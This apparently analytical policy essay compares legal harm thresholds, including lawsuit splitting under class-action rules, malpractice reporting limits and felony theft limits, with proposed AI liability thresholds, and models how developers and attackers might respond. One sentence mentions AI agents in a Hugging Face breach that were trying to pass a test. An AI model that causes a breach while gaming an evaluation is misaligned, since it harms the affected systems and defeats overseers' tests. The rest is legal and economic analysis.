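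Dow argued that the seven suits were really one mass action. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, mainly because of the exemption for claims joined at a defendant's request. Congress had foreseen that defendants would try to combine small suits and had barred it, and accepting Dow's argument would have had the same effect. The court also relied on an older principle that plaintiffs are "masters of their complaint" and may choose their court. If the workers later asked for a joint trial, Dow could try again.

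Four years later, the Eleventh Circuit reached the same result in *Scimone v. Carnival Corporation* (2013), where the motive was even clearer. The cruise ship Costa Concordia hit a rock off Italy in January 2012, and 32 people died. Thirty-nine passengers were already suing together in Florida when another 65 asked to join, which would have brought the total to 104. The 39 dropped their case, and the whole group filed two new ones with 48 and 56 plaintiffs. Some people who traveled on the same ticket ended up in different suits.

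Carnival argued that by dividing one group in this way, the passengers had implicitly proposed a joint trial. The judges replied that plaintiffs who split up to avoid a joint trial have not proposed one. They also pointed out that the passengers were accepting a real disadvantage, since they would have to go through two trials. The Third and Seventh Circuits had already allowed similar splits, and Courthouse News reports that the Ninth Circuit did so again for five suits over a Merck diabetes drug.

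### Asking the court to coordinate

Separate suits are expensive because the same witnesses testify repeatedly, and two juries may disagree about the same product. Plaintiffs who have split their claims therefore often want a court to recombine some of the work, but this can lose them the benefit of splitting.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Corber v. Xanodyne Pharmaceuticals* (2014), patients had filed more than 40 suits in California over painkillers containing propoxyphene. Each suit in the appeal had fewer than 100 plaintiffs. Lawyers for many of the patients asked the state courts to coordinate the suits before one judge "for all purposes", partly to avoid inconsistent judgments. The judges held, by nine votes to two, that "all purposes" includes trial, so the plaintiffs had proposed a joint trial and the companies could move the cases to federal court. The majority still accepted that plaintiffs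 may split their claims, comparing this to structuring a transaction to stay outside a statute. If the lawyers had asked for coordination only of pretrial work, the cases would probably have stayed in state court.

The dissenters, including the judge who wrote *Tanoh*, objected that the word "trial" never appeared in the request, which dealt mostly with sharing documents and witness interviews. On either view, the outcome depended on how the lawyers had worded a motion, not on any change in the patients' injuries.

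Lawyers have since become more careful. The Second Circuit's *Bacher v. Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2024) involved 853 people from 36 states who sued over the heartburn drug Zantac. One law firm filed nine nearly identical suits in Connecticut, seven with 99 plaintiffs each and two with 80 each. The firm then asked to consolidate all nine, citing a court rule about cases that "should be tried together". By two votes to one, the court decided that the plaintiffs had wanted only pretrial consolidation, which kept the suits below the threshold. One reason was that moving the cases to a specialized docket cost $335 each, so combining them first would save $2,680. The court also relied on the plaintiffs' obvious effort to stay out of federal court by keeping each suit under 100 people.

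The Sixth Circuit had taken the opposite approach the year before in *Adams v. 3M*, refusing to consider lawyers' private intentions. McConnell (2023), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, reports that those cases went to federal court. The same motion might therefore succeed in Connecticut but fail in Kentucky.

### How closely the suits fit the line

These opinions give enough figures to compare the number of suits with the fewest that would have kept every suit below 100.

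| Case | Plaintiffs | Suits filed | Fewest suits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tanoh* | 664 | 7 | 7 |
| *Scimone* | 104 | 2 | 2 |
| *Abrahamsen v. ConocoPhillips* (Third Circuit, 2012) | 123 | 4 | 2 |
| *Bacher* | 853 | 9 | 9 |

In three of the four cases, the lawyers split the plaintiffs into no more suits than they needed to stay under 100, as one would expect if each extra suit costs something and the threshold is the only reason to split. Four cases can't show how common the practice is, especially since they reached an appeals court only because a defendant objected. But they are easier to interpret than the tax data, because no curve fitting is needed to explain why seven suits had exactly 99 plaintiffs.

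Staying in state court did not win the Zantac case. According to Bexis (2025), on the same defense blog, a Connecticut court dismissed several hundred of the plaintiffs in August 2025 because it had no jurisdiction over the out-of-state companies. That rule applies regardless of how many people sue, so keeping each suit under 100 plaintiffs did not protect them from it. Bexis adds that similar claims had already failed over causation, both in the combined federal proceedings and in Delaware.

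The plaintiff count can also be very low when many people stand to gain. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hood v. AU Optronics Corporation* (2014), Mississippi had sued alone but wanted compensation for injuries to its citizens. The Court held that this was not a mass action, because the state was the only plaintiff. That fits Knight's earlier recommendation, in a law review note, to count only the formal parties to a single case. Counting this way makes the threshold simple to apply, but the count may have little to do with how many people were hurt.

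### Promises to seek less than $5 million

The dollar threshold has produced more varied results. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Standard Fire Insurance Co. v. Knowles* (2013), an Arkansas homeowner sued his insurer on behalf of "hundreds, and possibly thousands" of policyholders, claiming that it had left a contractor's fee out of its payments. He promised that the class would seek less than $5 million. The trial judge found that the claims would otherwise have come to just over $5 million, but sent the case back to state court because of the promise.

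The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Until a court certifies a class, the person who brings the case can't limit how much other people may recover, so the promise bound only Greg Knowles. The judge should have ignored it and added up the claims, as the statute requires. Otherwise, the Court warned, lawyers could divide a $100 million case into 21 suits of slightly under $5 million each.

An individual can still stay below a dollar threshold by making a binding promise to seek less than the claim is worth. Someone with a $90,000 claim who wants to stay under the ordinary $75,000 line for federal court gives up at least $15,000. Splitting a large lawsuit into smaller ones is attractive because it can avoid this loss.

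In *Freeman*, the Sixth Circuit case, about 300 landowners in Tennessee sued a paper mill for polluting their river and limited their claim to $4.9 million. They later divided it into five suits, each covering about six months of pollution and limited to $4.9 million. This raised the most they could recover to $24.5 million while keeping every suit under the threshold. Their lawyer admitted in court that avoiding the act was the only reason for the division. The Sixth Circuit added the five suits together, but it limited its ruling to cases where the plaintiffs have no plausible reason for the division other than to avoid federal court.

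The landowners may not have needed to split their claims. They received a total of $2 million in an earlier case covering about six years of pollution, and at that rate two and a half years would be worth roughly $800,000, below the $5 million threshold. The court also discussed *Proffitt v. Abbott Labs*, in which lawyers divided an alleged antitrust conspiracy into eleven one-year suits and limited each to $4,999,000. A trial judge treated the suits as one.

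The act has no provision for adding separate class actions together, so the Sixth Circuit relied on Congress's purpose. The dissenting judge thought this was a mistake, because each discharge into the river could be a new legal wrong and state law allowed a separate suit for each period. In *Susan Marple, et al v. T-Mobile Central LLC* (2011), the Eighth Circuit also declined to follow *Freeman*. It reasoned that Congress had given detailed instructions for adding up claims within a class action and would have done the same for claims in different class actions if it had wanted courts to combine them.

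*Freeman* and *Tanoh* are easier to reconcile than they look. In *Freeman*, the same landowners brought all five suits and stood to collect five times as much as they could in one. Each plantation worker in *Tanoh* appeared in only one suit and could recover no more than without the split. A court that wants to stop only the first kind of splitting can ask whether it increases the amount any plaintiff could recover.

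### Malpractice settlements

In the cases above, the defendant wanted to add the claims up and had good reason to expose the split. Thresholds for reporting medical malpractice are different because both sides may want to stay below them. California's Business and Professions Code requires insurers to report a doctor's malpractice settlement to the state medical board if it exceeds $30,000. A patient with a claim worth about $32,000 may gladly take $29,999 today, and the doctor avoids a report that could lead to an investigation. This hurts future patients, who take no part in the negotiation.

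Lawyers tell stories of settlements at $29,999, but these anecdotes don't show how often this happens. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals and licensing boards consult, has no minimum amount, so it covers California settlements on both sides of $30,000. A researcher could check it for an unusual number of settlements just below that amount.

The federal database has a different weakness, because a report requires a named practitioner. If a patient sues both a surgeon and a hospital, drops the surgeon and then settles with the hospital, the payment may never appear under the surgeon's name. This reclassifies the payment as the hospital's, although the amount and the injury are the same. Federal guidance covers the most obvious version by requiring a report when the parties dropped the practitioner as a condition of the settlement. But they can reach that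 understanding without writing it down, and no one can tell from the database how many do, because a payment with no named practitioner leaves no entry.

Removing a minimum takes away the reason to settle for $29,999, but people can still argue over whose payment it was, so the records may still be incomplete.

### What this means for splitting AI harm

Splitting was easy in these cases because the threshold applied to each lawsuit, and lawyers could file more lawsuits without changing the underlying harm. Most AI harm thresholds count the harm itself, so filing more suits should not change the total. Under SB 3444, victims who had lost $1.2 billion could not escape the developer's immunity just by suing in two groups with losses of $600 million each. They would have to argue that the attacks were separate harms.

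That argument would be about the meaning of "incident" or "harm". In the class action cases, courts were most willing to combine claims where lawmakers had told them to, as in *Knowles*, and mostly refused where lawmakers had not. *Freeman* is the exception, and other judges have read it narrowly. The ARCH Act's twelve-month rule gives courts such an instruction for deaths, but SB 53 gives none, and lawmakers removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft. A developer that had reported one cyberattack as several incidents could cite that deletion, much as the plantation workers relied on the exemption that Congress wrote.

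The state could reasonably reply that courts let plaintiffs split their claims partly because American law traditionally allows them to choose where to sue and interprets federal jurisdiction narrowly. A developer has no similar right to decide how many incidents it caused. The state could also hold the developer to its own words, as the judges in *Corber* held the plaintiffs to theirs. If a company reports two $700 million incidents to California but tells its insurer that they were a single event, to pay one deductible instead of two, it will struggle to defend the first account.

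## Whether attackers respond to thresholds

The lawyers who filed suits with 99 plaintiffs knew where the threshold was, controlled the count and gained from staying below it. People who misuse an AI model to cause harm are in a very different position because their punishment doesn't depend on the harm thresholds in SB 53, SB 3444 and the ARCH Act, which determine what the developer must report or pay.

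A threshold could still affect attacks indirectly. Developers might concentrate their safeguards on harm above the threshold, which would leave smaller attacks easier to carry out. An attacker might also aim above the threshold to hurt the developer, or below it to spare them.

### Where developers put their safeguards

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. Account monitoring would stop ten cyberattacks a year that each cause $20 million of damage. A stricter release process would cut the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion attack from 0.3% to 0.2%. The monitoring would prevent $200 million of damage a year and the release process an average of $1.5 million, so the public would be much better off with the monitoring.

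Under the ARCH Act, the developer would owe the full $1.5 billion after the large attack, so the release process is worth $1.5 million a year to the developer. The value of the monitoring depends on how often victims of the small attacks could win a negligence case. If they had a 30% chance, the monitoring would save the developer $60 million a year, and the developer would choose it over the release process. But victims may never learn which AI model an intruder used. If they had only a 0.5% chance of winning, the monitoring would save just $1 million a year, and the developer would choose the release process. The threshold therefore distorts this choice mainly when developers face almost no liability for small attacks, which may well be the case for misuse.

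Developers also can't easily direct safeguards at harm of a particular size. When someone asks a model for help breaking into a network, the developer doesn't know whether the damage will be $2 million or $2 billion. A refusal that prevents large attacks should prevent many small ones too. The more serious concern is that developers might neglect whole categories of attack. A developer that cared only about SB 53's list of conduct might guard closely against biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but do less about cyberattacks that a criminal supervises.

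### Metal detectors and kidnappings

If developers left some attacks easier than others, attackers might switch to the easier ones. Economists who study terrorism call this substitution. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government chooses its defenses first and terrorists then choose their attacks. A defense that makes one type of attack more expensive or less likely to succeed makes the other types more attractive by comparison.

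The best-known evidence comes from the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that tracked several types of attack together to detect whether a fall in one came with a rise in another. Hijackings fell after airports installed the detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. When governments fortified their embassies, sieges fell in the long run but assassinations rose.

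According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders described the shift as roughly one for one between hijackings and other complicated attacks such as kidnappings. The detectors may still have reduced harm, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than a hijacking. But attackers don't always switch to something less harmful. In an article from the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concludes that when terrorists bypassed buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

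The evidence that detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence that attackers switched to other kinds of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A research summary from Public Safety Canada also finds that detectors reduce hijackings, but says only that they may shift terrorists to other attacks. It also notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

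Metal detectors guarded against a method of attack rather than an amount of harm. Similarly, if developers made one kind of misuse much harder, some attackers would probably switch to another, and total damage could rise or fall. The study gives much less reason to expect that an attacker planning $2 billion of damage would settle for $900 million.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

If attackers had moved toward smaller harms, AI-assisted attacks should mostly consist of many modest incidents. Reports from late 2026 partly fit that description. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks to come, although experts had not yet seen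 attackers exploit many more software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Japan has published more detailed figures. Businesses there reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's news article *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

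Some of these incidents were large. The 2,094 cases reported between April and mid-October affected about 260 million people, counting some people more than once. Six cases affected more than 10 million people each, so fewer than 0.3% of the incidents accounted for at least 23% of the total. These figures count people whose data leaked, not dollars or injuries, so they can't show whether losses bunch below $1 billion. A breach of 10 million records would reach $1 billion only if each record counted as $100 of damage.

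On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had used AI against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (A Trump administration executive order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement gives much indication of how large the harm was.

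A large number of small incidents would not by itself show that attackers were responding to a legal line, because small crimes outnumber large ones almost everywhere, with or without a threshold. Better evidence would be a gap in losses just above $1 billion, or a change in attack sizes after a state adopted a threshold. SB 53 took effect in January, eight months before the rise the NCSC reported, and the attacks also increased in countries with different laws.

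Cheaper tools explain the rise much better. The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to commercial models. It found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

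If liability led frontier developers to restrict their models, an attacker might switch to an open model instead of changing targets. Once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer generally can't monitor what they do with it or cut off their access.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

It is harder to test whether attackers would aim for one side of a developer's threshold. The closest evidence concerns offenders whose own punishment or chance of being caught depends on a threshold. These offenders have much more at stake than an attacker usually has in a developer's liability, so if they don't respond to thresholds, attackers probably won't either.

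Some offenders respond to thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and people who want to avoid a report sometimes split their cash into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a debt. After learning about the reporting rules, he went to several banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

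Under the aggregation rule for cash reports, a bank must add together cash deposits made on the same business day if it knows they are for the same person, and must do the same for withdrawals. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a crime, even if the money is legal. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned Waldemar Ratzlaf's conviction for structuring because the jury had not had to find that he knew it was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove such knowledge.

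Cash is unusually easy to keep below a threshold because its owner knows exactly how much there is and can divide it without losing any of its value. An attacker who damages a computer network has neither advantage.

### Stolen goods and felony limits

Most American states treat theft as a felony once the stolen goods are worth more than a fixed amount. In 2018, stealing an $800 bicycle could lead to a felony charge in 12 states, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Safely Raise Their Felony Theft Thresholds, Research Shows* (2018). When a state raises its limit, the expected punishment falls for stealing goods worth between the old limit and the new one, so thieves who pay attention to the limit might steal more.

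Thirty states raised their felony theft thresholds between 2000 and 2012. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Effects of Changing Felony Theft Thresholds* (2017) reports that these increases had no statistically significant effect on property crime or larceny, the category that includes shoplifting. Larceny fell by 34% in those states from 1998 to 2015, and by 35% in the 20 states that had not raised their thresholds.

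Later research contradicts that finding. In *Better stealing than dealing*, Billings, Makowsky and colleagues studied changes to the limit in 40 states from 2005 to 2019. They found that theft increased after a state raised its limit, and that the increase grew over time. One of the researchers writes in a 2025 blog post, also titled *Better Stealing than Dealing*, that the increase began within six months and lasted for three years. Burglary and robbery, which are felonies whatever the goods are worth, did not increase.

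Pew used crimes reported to the police and tested for an effect in the year after each change, so it could have missed one that took longer to develop. Billings and colleagues used arrests, which also depend on policing, although they found no change in how intensively officers enforced the law. The later result is fairly convincing because there was no effect on burglary and robbery, which a general rise in crime or policing would probably have affected too.

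Billings and colleagues also found evidence that some people switched from selling drugs to stealing because a state had raised its theft limit, which lowered the expected punishment for theft. Drug arrests fell after the change, and former prisoners with convictions for selling drugs became less likely to return to prison for a new drug crime. This supports the idea that offenders respond to penalties, but it doesn't show that thieves choose goods worth just less than the limit.

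Recorded theft values cluster around felony limits, but thieves may not be responsible. A Princeton student thesis, *Drawing the Line* (2026), studied Virginia, which raised its limit from $200 to $500 in 2018 and to $1,000 in 2020. Recorded values became more concentrated around each new limit, but the effect was stronger above the limit, while a thief trying to avoid a felony would want to stay below it. The thesis attributes part of the clustering to round numbers and to the way officials value stolen goods.

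### Crack cocaine cases at 280 grams

Federal drug cases provide clearer evidence on who changes the recorded amounts. Trafficking more than a set weight of crack cocaine carries a minimum sentence of ten years. In 2010, Congress raised that weight from 50 grams to 280 grams. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) compared about 50,000 cases from before and after the change. The share recorded at 280 to 290 grams, where cases had not clustered before, rose from 0.5% to 3.8%.

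These cases clustered at or just above 280 grams, whereas dealers trying to avoid the ten-year minimum would have stayed just below it. Most of the increase there seems to have come from cases that would previously have had a lower recorded weight. Tuttle found no cluster at 280 grams in records of drug seizures, and surveys of drug use and selling didn't suggest that offenders had responded either.

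The cluster did appear in prosecutors' case files, and about 20% to 30% of prosecutors were responsible for it. Prosecutors can often increase the recorded weight legally, because the law counts all the drugs a defendant trafficked, not only those the police found. They can rely on an informant's testimony or include drugs that other members of a conspiracy handled. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants but only 1.4 points for white defendants, a gap that Tuttle could not explain by differences in their drug involvement.

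A stricter standard of proof reduced the practice. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that any fact triggering a minimum sentence must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

A cluster of AI incidents near a harm threshold would therefore not prove that attackers had aimed for it. Under the ARCH Act, claimants could create a cluster just above $1 billion by finding a few more losses, much as prosecutors found a few more grams of drugs.

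### Cyber operations below an armed attack

Governments have more lawyers and better information than drug dealers, and they have a reason to limit the harm from their cyber operations. Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defense against an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A state that steals data or disrupts a few companies can therefore hurt a rival without giving it a legal right to respond with military force.

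States seem to keep most of their cyber operations below the threshold of an armed attack. But smaller operations are also cheaper and easier to deny, so the legal line is only one possible reason. The threshold has no fixed figure, so it is impossible to check whether operations bunch just below it. In 2021, the NATO countries said that several significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. This works like a loose aggregation rule and makes splitting an operation into parts a less reliable way to stay below the threshold.

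The threshold that matters to states, the point at which an attack could provoke a war, is also far from $1 billion. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, yet no government publicly treated it as an armed attack. A state could therefore take care to avoid war and still cause ten times the damage that triggers strict liability under the ARCH Act.

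### When the penalty stops rising

A threshold can also affect how much harm someone does after crossing it. Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse act more severely. The economist George Stigler argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. If the penalty stops rising past a threshold, a person who has already crossed it has less reason to avoid doing more harm.

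Penalties for cyberattacks can level off in this way. In the 2015 version of the federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended sentence for fraud and many computer crimes rises with the victims' losses, but the highest step begins at $550 million. An attacker who has already caused $600 million of damage would not move to a higher step by causing $2 billion.

However, an attacker also has to consider the chance of getting caught. Steven Shavell's *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (1992) analyzes the expected penalty, which is the sentence multiplied by that chance. Suppose the sentence is 20 years for either amount of damage, but police catch 10% of people who cause $600 million and 15% of those who cause $2 billion, because larger attacks attract more investigators. The expected sentence rises from two years to three, so the attacker still has some reason to stop at $600 million.

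SB 3444 would also have removed most of the developer's marginal deterrence above $1 billion. If that made the developer slower to cut off an attacker's access, the attacker would benefit even if he had never heard of the bill. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. A company must file one report whether an incident seriously injures 51 people or 5,000, but its ordinary negligence liability still rises with the number of victims.

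### Which attackers could aim at a threshold

To aim at a developer's threshold, an attacker would have to know about it, care about the developer's liability, and be able to predict and control the total harm. Most criminals want money or data and have no reason to care whether a developer files a report with California. Someone planning a mass killing is also unlikely to stop at 50 victims to keep a developer below a reporting threshold. The AI agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they considered the reporting rules.

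Under the ARCH Act, an attacker with a grudge against the developer, or a financial bet against it, would want to push the damage above $1 billion. Under SB 3444, the same attacker would do better to keep it at $990 million, because the developer could escape liability above $1 billion.

The ARCH Act could also help an attacker extort a developer. Suppose an attack has already caused $985 million of damage. If crossing the threshold would add about $700 million to the developer's expected payment, as in the earlier example, the attacker could demand a large sum to stop. But the threat would work only if both sides knew the damage to within about 1.5% during the attack, and courts might take years to settle that figure.

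Attackers have often been badly wrong about how much harm they would cause. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit Russian companies. The terrorists who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 hoped to bring down both towers, but the bomb killed six people and did about $550 million of damage. An attacker can choose a small target or a large one, but choosing between $990 million and $1,010 million of damage would require much finer control.

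Deaths are easier to count than dollars, so the hundredth death in the ARCH Act's twelve-month total might be a more realistic target. Outsiders would rarely know when a developer's total had reached 99, but an employee with access to the company's incident files might. Even then, a court would have to agree with the company's count and find that its model had caused the hundredth death.

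## Graduated liability rules compared with bright lines

A developer, like an attacker, can't control in advance the damage to within a few million dollars. The developer faces a range of possible losses, and a liability rule affects its safety spending through the average payment it would owe across that range. A simple model makes it possible to compare a bright line at $1 billion with liability that rises gradually or has no harm threshold.

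### One developer under five rules

Suppose each incident causes between $10 million and $100 billion of damage, and the chance that damage exceeds an amount x within that range is $10 million ÷ x. One incident in ten then exceeds $100 million, and one in a hundred exceeds $1 billion. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which statisticians often use when a few disasters account for much of the total loss.

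| Damage from the incident | Share of incidents | Contribution to average damage |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 90% | $23.0 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 9% | $23.0 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.9% | $23.0 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.09% | $23.0 million |
| $100 billion (the cap) | 0.01% | $10.0 million |
| All incidents | 100% | $102.1 million |

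The first four rows contribute equally to the average because losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Incidents below $1 billion contribute about $46 million of the average, and the 1% of incidents above $1 billion contribute about $56 million.

Suppose also that victims have a 30% chance of proving negligence, as in the earlier examples, and ignore legal costs. The table shows the developer's expected liability per incident, first if it can pay any judgment and then if it has only $20 billion.

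| Rule | Can pay any judgment | Has $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence at every size | $30.6 million | $25.8 million |
| Negligence up to $1 billion, no liability above (SB 3444) | $13.8 million | $13.8 million |
| Negligence up to $1 billion, strict liability for the whole loss above (ARCH Act) | $69.9 million | $53.8 million |
| Strict liability only for the part of a loss above $1 billion | $62.9 million | $47.1 million |
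| Strict liability from the first dollar | $102.1 million | $86.0 million |

The ARCH Act figure, for example, is 30% of the $46 million from smaller incidents plus all of the $56 million from larger ones. The developer's expected payment equals the damage only under strict liability from the first dollar, and only if the developer can pay. Under SB 3444's shield, the developer would pay for less than a seventh of the damage.

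These results depend heavily on the exponent, and nobody knows the right one for AI incidents. With an exponent of 2, large disasters would be much rarer, and 99% of the expected damage would come from incidents below $1 billion. A rule that applied only above that threshold would hardly affect the developer's incentives.

### Damage beyond the developer's assets

A developer with $20 billion can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, so economists would call it judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the liability as if it were only $30,000, so they may take too little care or engage in a dangerous activity they should have avoided.

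In the model, only one incident in 2,000 causes losses above $20 billion, but the amount that a developer with $20 billion could not pay averages $16 million across all incidents. This shortfall reduces the expected payment by 16% under strict liability from the first dollar and by 23% under the ARCH Act. The reduction is larger under the ARCH Act because most of its liability comes from incidents above $1 billion. A developer with $50 billion would leave only about $7 million per incident unpaid.

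Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. It prevents an average of $100 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, though, a developer that can pay at most $20 billion won't buy it, because it lowers the developer's expected liability by only $20 million a year. Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. A developer that doesn't buy it expects to pay 0.3% of $20 billion, or $60 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

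That advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they have only a 30% chance of proving it, skipping the safeguard costs the developer an expected $18 million a year, and the developer again won't buy one. The theory is also open to objection, because in Shavell's model care takes effort but doesn't use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. AI safeguards mostly cost money, so it is hard to say which rule would work better for a developer that can't pay damages in full.

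### Aiming for $999 million

The five rules also differ in how much they reward a developer for taking more care. Suppose a faster way of shutting down a misbehaving model would reduce the damage from every incident by 10%, saving the public $10.2 million per incident.

| Rule | Developer's saving per incident |
|---|---|
| Negligence at every size | $3.1 million |
| SB 3444 | $1.1 million |
| ARCH Act | $7.7 million |
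| Strict liability only above $1 billion | $7.0 million |
| Strict liability from the first dollar | $10.2 million |

Under the ARCH Act, a faster shutdown that cut damage by 10% would reduce the developer's expected liability by $7.7 million, and a 5% cut would reduce it by $3.8 million, almost exactly half as much. Expected liability changes smoothly with care, even though the payment after an accident jumps at $1 billion. The jump accounts for only $0.7 million of the $7.7 million saving, because the faster shutdown would move just one incident in a thousand below the line. The developer therefore can't aim for $999 million in damage by adjusting its level of care.

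The best reply to the worry that harm thresholds will cause bunching, as economists found in Pakistani tax returns, is that developers have less control over the losses they cause than those taxpayers had over the income they reported. A developer can only make large losses somewhat less likely, and it would want to do that under almost any rule that makes it pay for them.

An exception arises when a developer can set a hard limit on losses. If an AI agent makes payments for banks, its developer could aim just below the threshold by having the agent stop automatically once it had moved $990 million. In the model, a limit like that on all damage would save a developer under the ARCH Act about $53 million per incident and benefit the public by preventing about $46 million of damage.

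A more serious problem is that the ARCH Act gives developers no additional incentive to prevent incidents that cause less than $1 billion of damage. A safeguard that prevented half of these incidents would avoid an average of $23 million of damage but save the developer only $6.9 million. If victims had only a 0.5% chance of winning, as they might when they can't tell which model an attacker used, the developer would save about $115,000. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would halve the expected damage below it, from $46 million to $23 million.

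The randomness also disappears once an accident has happened. A developer that could argue any loss down by 20% would escape the ARCH Act's strict liability in a fifth of the incidents that actually exceeded $1 billion. This would lower its $70 million expected liability per incident by less than $2 million, so the prospect would barely affect how much care it took beforehand. But the expected payment to victims of a $1.1 billion attack would fall from the full amount to about a quarter of it. Arguing losses down could also make the public record badly wrong about how often such disasters happen.

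Removing the threshold would reduce the incentive to understate harm near it, but would not eliminate that incentive. Under strict liability from the first dollar, a developer would save one dollar for every dollar it cut from the recorded loss, whatever the size of the incident. Reducing a recorded loss from $1,020 million to $990 million would therefore save it $30 million, compared with $723 million under the ARCH Act.

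### Liability without a harm threshold

Several federal proposals would apply liability to AI harm of any size. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue AI developers as they can sue the maker of a defective toy, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025).

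The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, covers physical injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, and serious emotional distress, with no minimum amount. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing its system or warning about it. If the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had taken "all possible care". Victims would still have to show a defect, so this is narrower than strict liability for all harm. In design cases, however, a court could infer a defect from the type of incident without proof of exactly what went wrong, which could help victims who don't have access to the company's internal information.

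In the model, a rule that gave victims a 68% chance of winning at every incident size would produce the same expected liability as the ARCH Act. Liability would not jump at $1 billion, and the developer's incentive to prevent smaller incidents would more than double. Bankruptcy would also reduce expected payments slightly less. A developer with $20 billion would expect to pay $58.9 million per incident, compared with $53.8 million under the ARCH Act. It is not known whether the AI LEAD Act would raise victims' chances to 68%.

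If a developer can't pay, the bill also lets a court hold the deployer (the person or company using the system) liable to the same extent. This would give a bank choosing an AI agent a reason to check whether its supplier could pay for a disaster. But the deployer may have less money than the developer, and in a deliberate attack the deployer may be the attacker.

Compliance with safety regulations would count in a developer's favor but would not rule out liability. Under SB 3444, by contrast, publishing a safety protocol was one of the conditions for complete immunity from liability for harms above $1 billion.

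Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act) seems to go further. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That matters for catastrophic harm because most victims of a large cyberattack would never have used the model involved. None of these accounts mentions a minimum amount of harm.

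A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy is limited by subject rather than by the amount of harm. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil and would extend to companies that operate AI agents. A developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that a breach had cost only $900 million, but could still dispute whether the incident was hacking.

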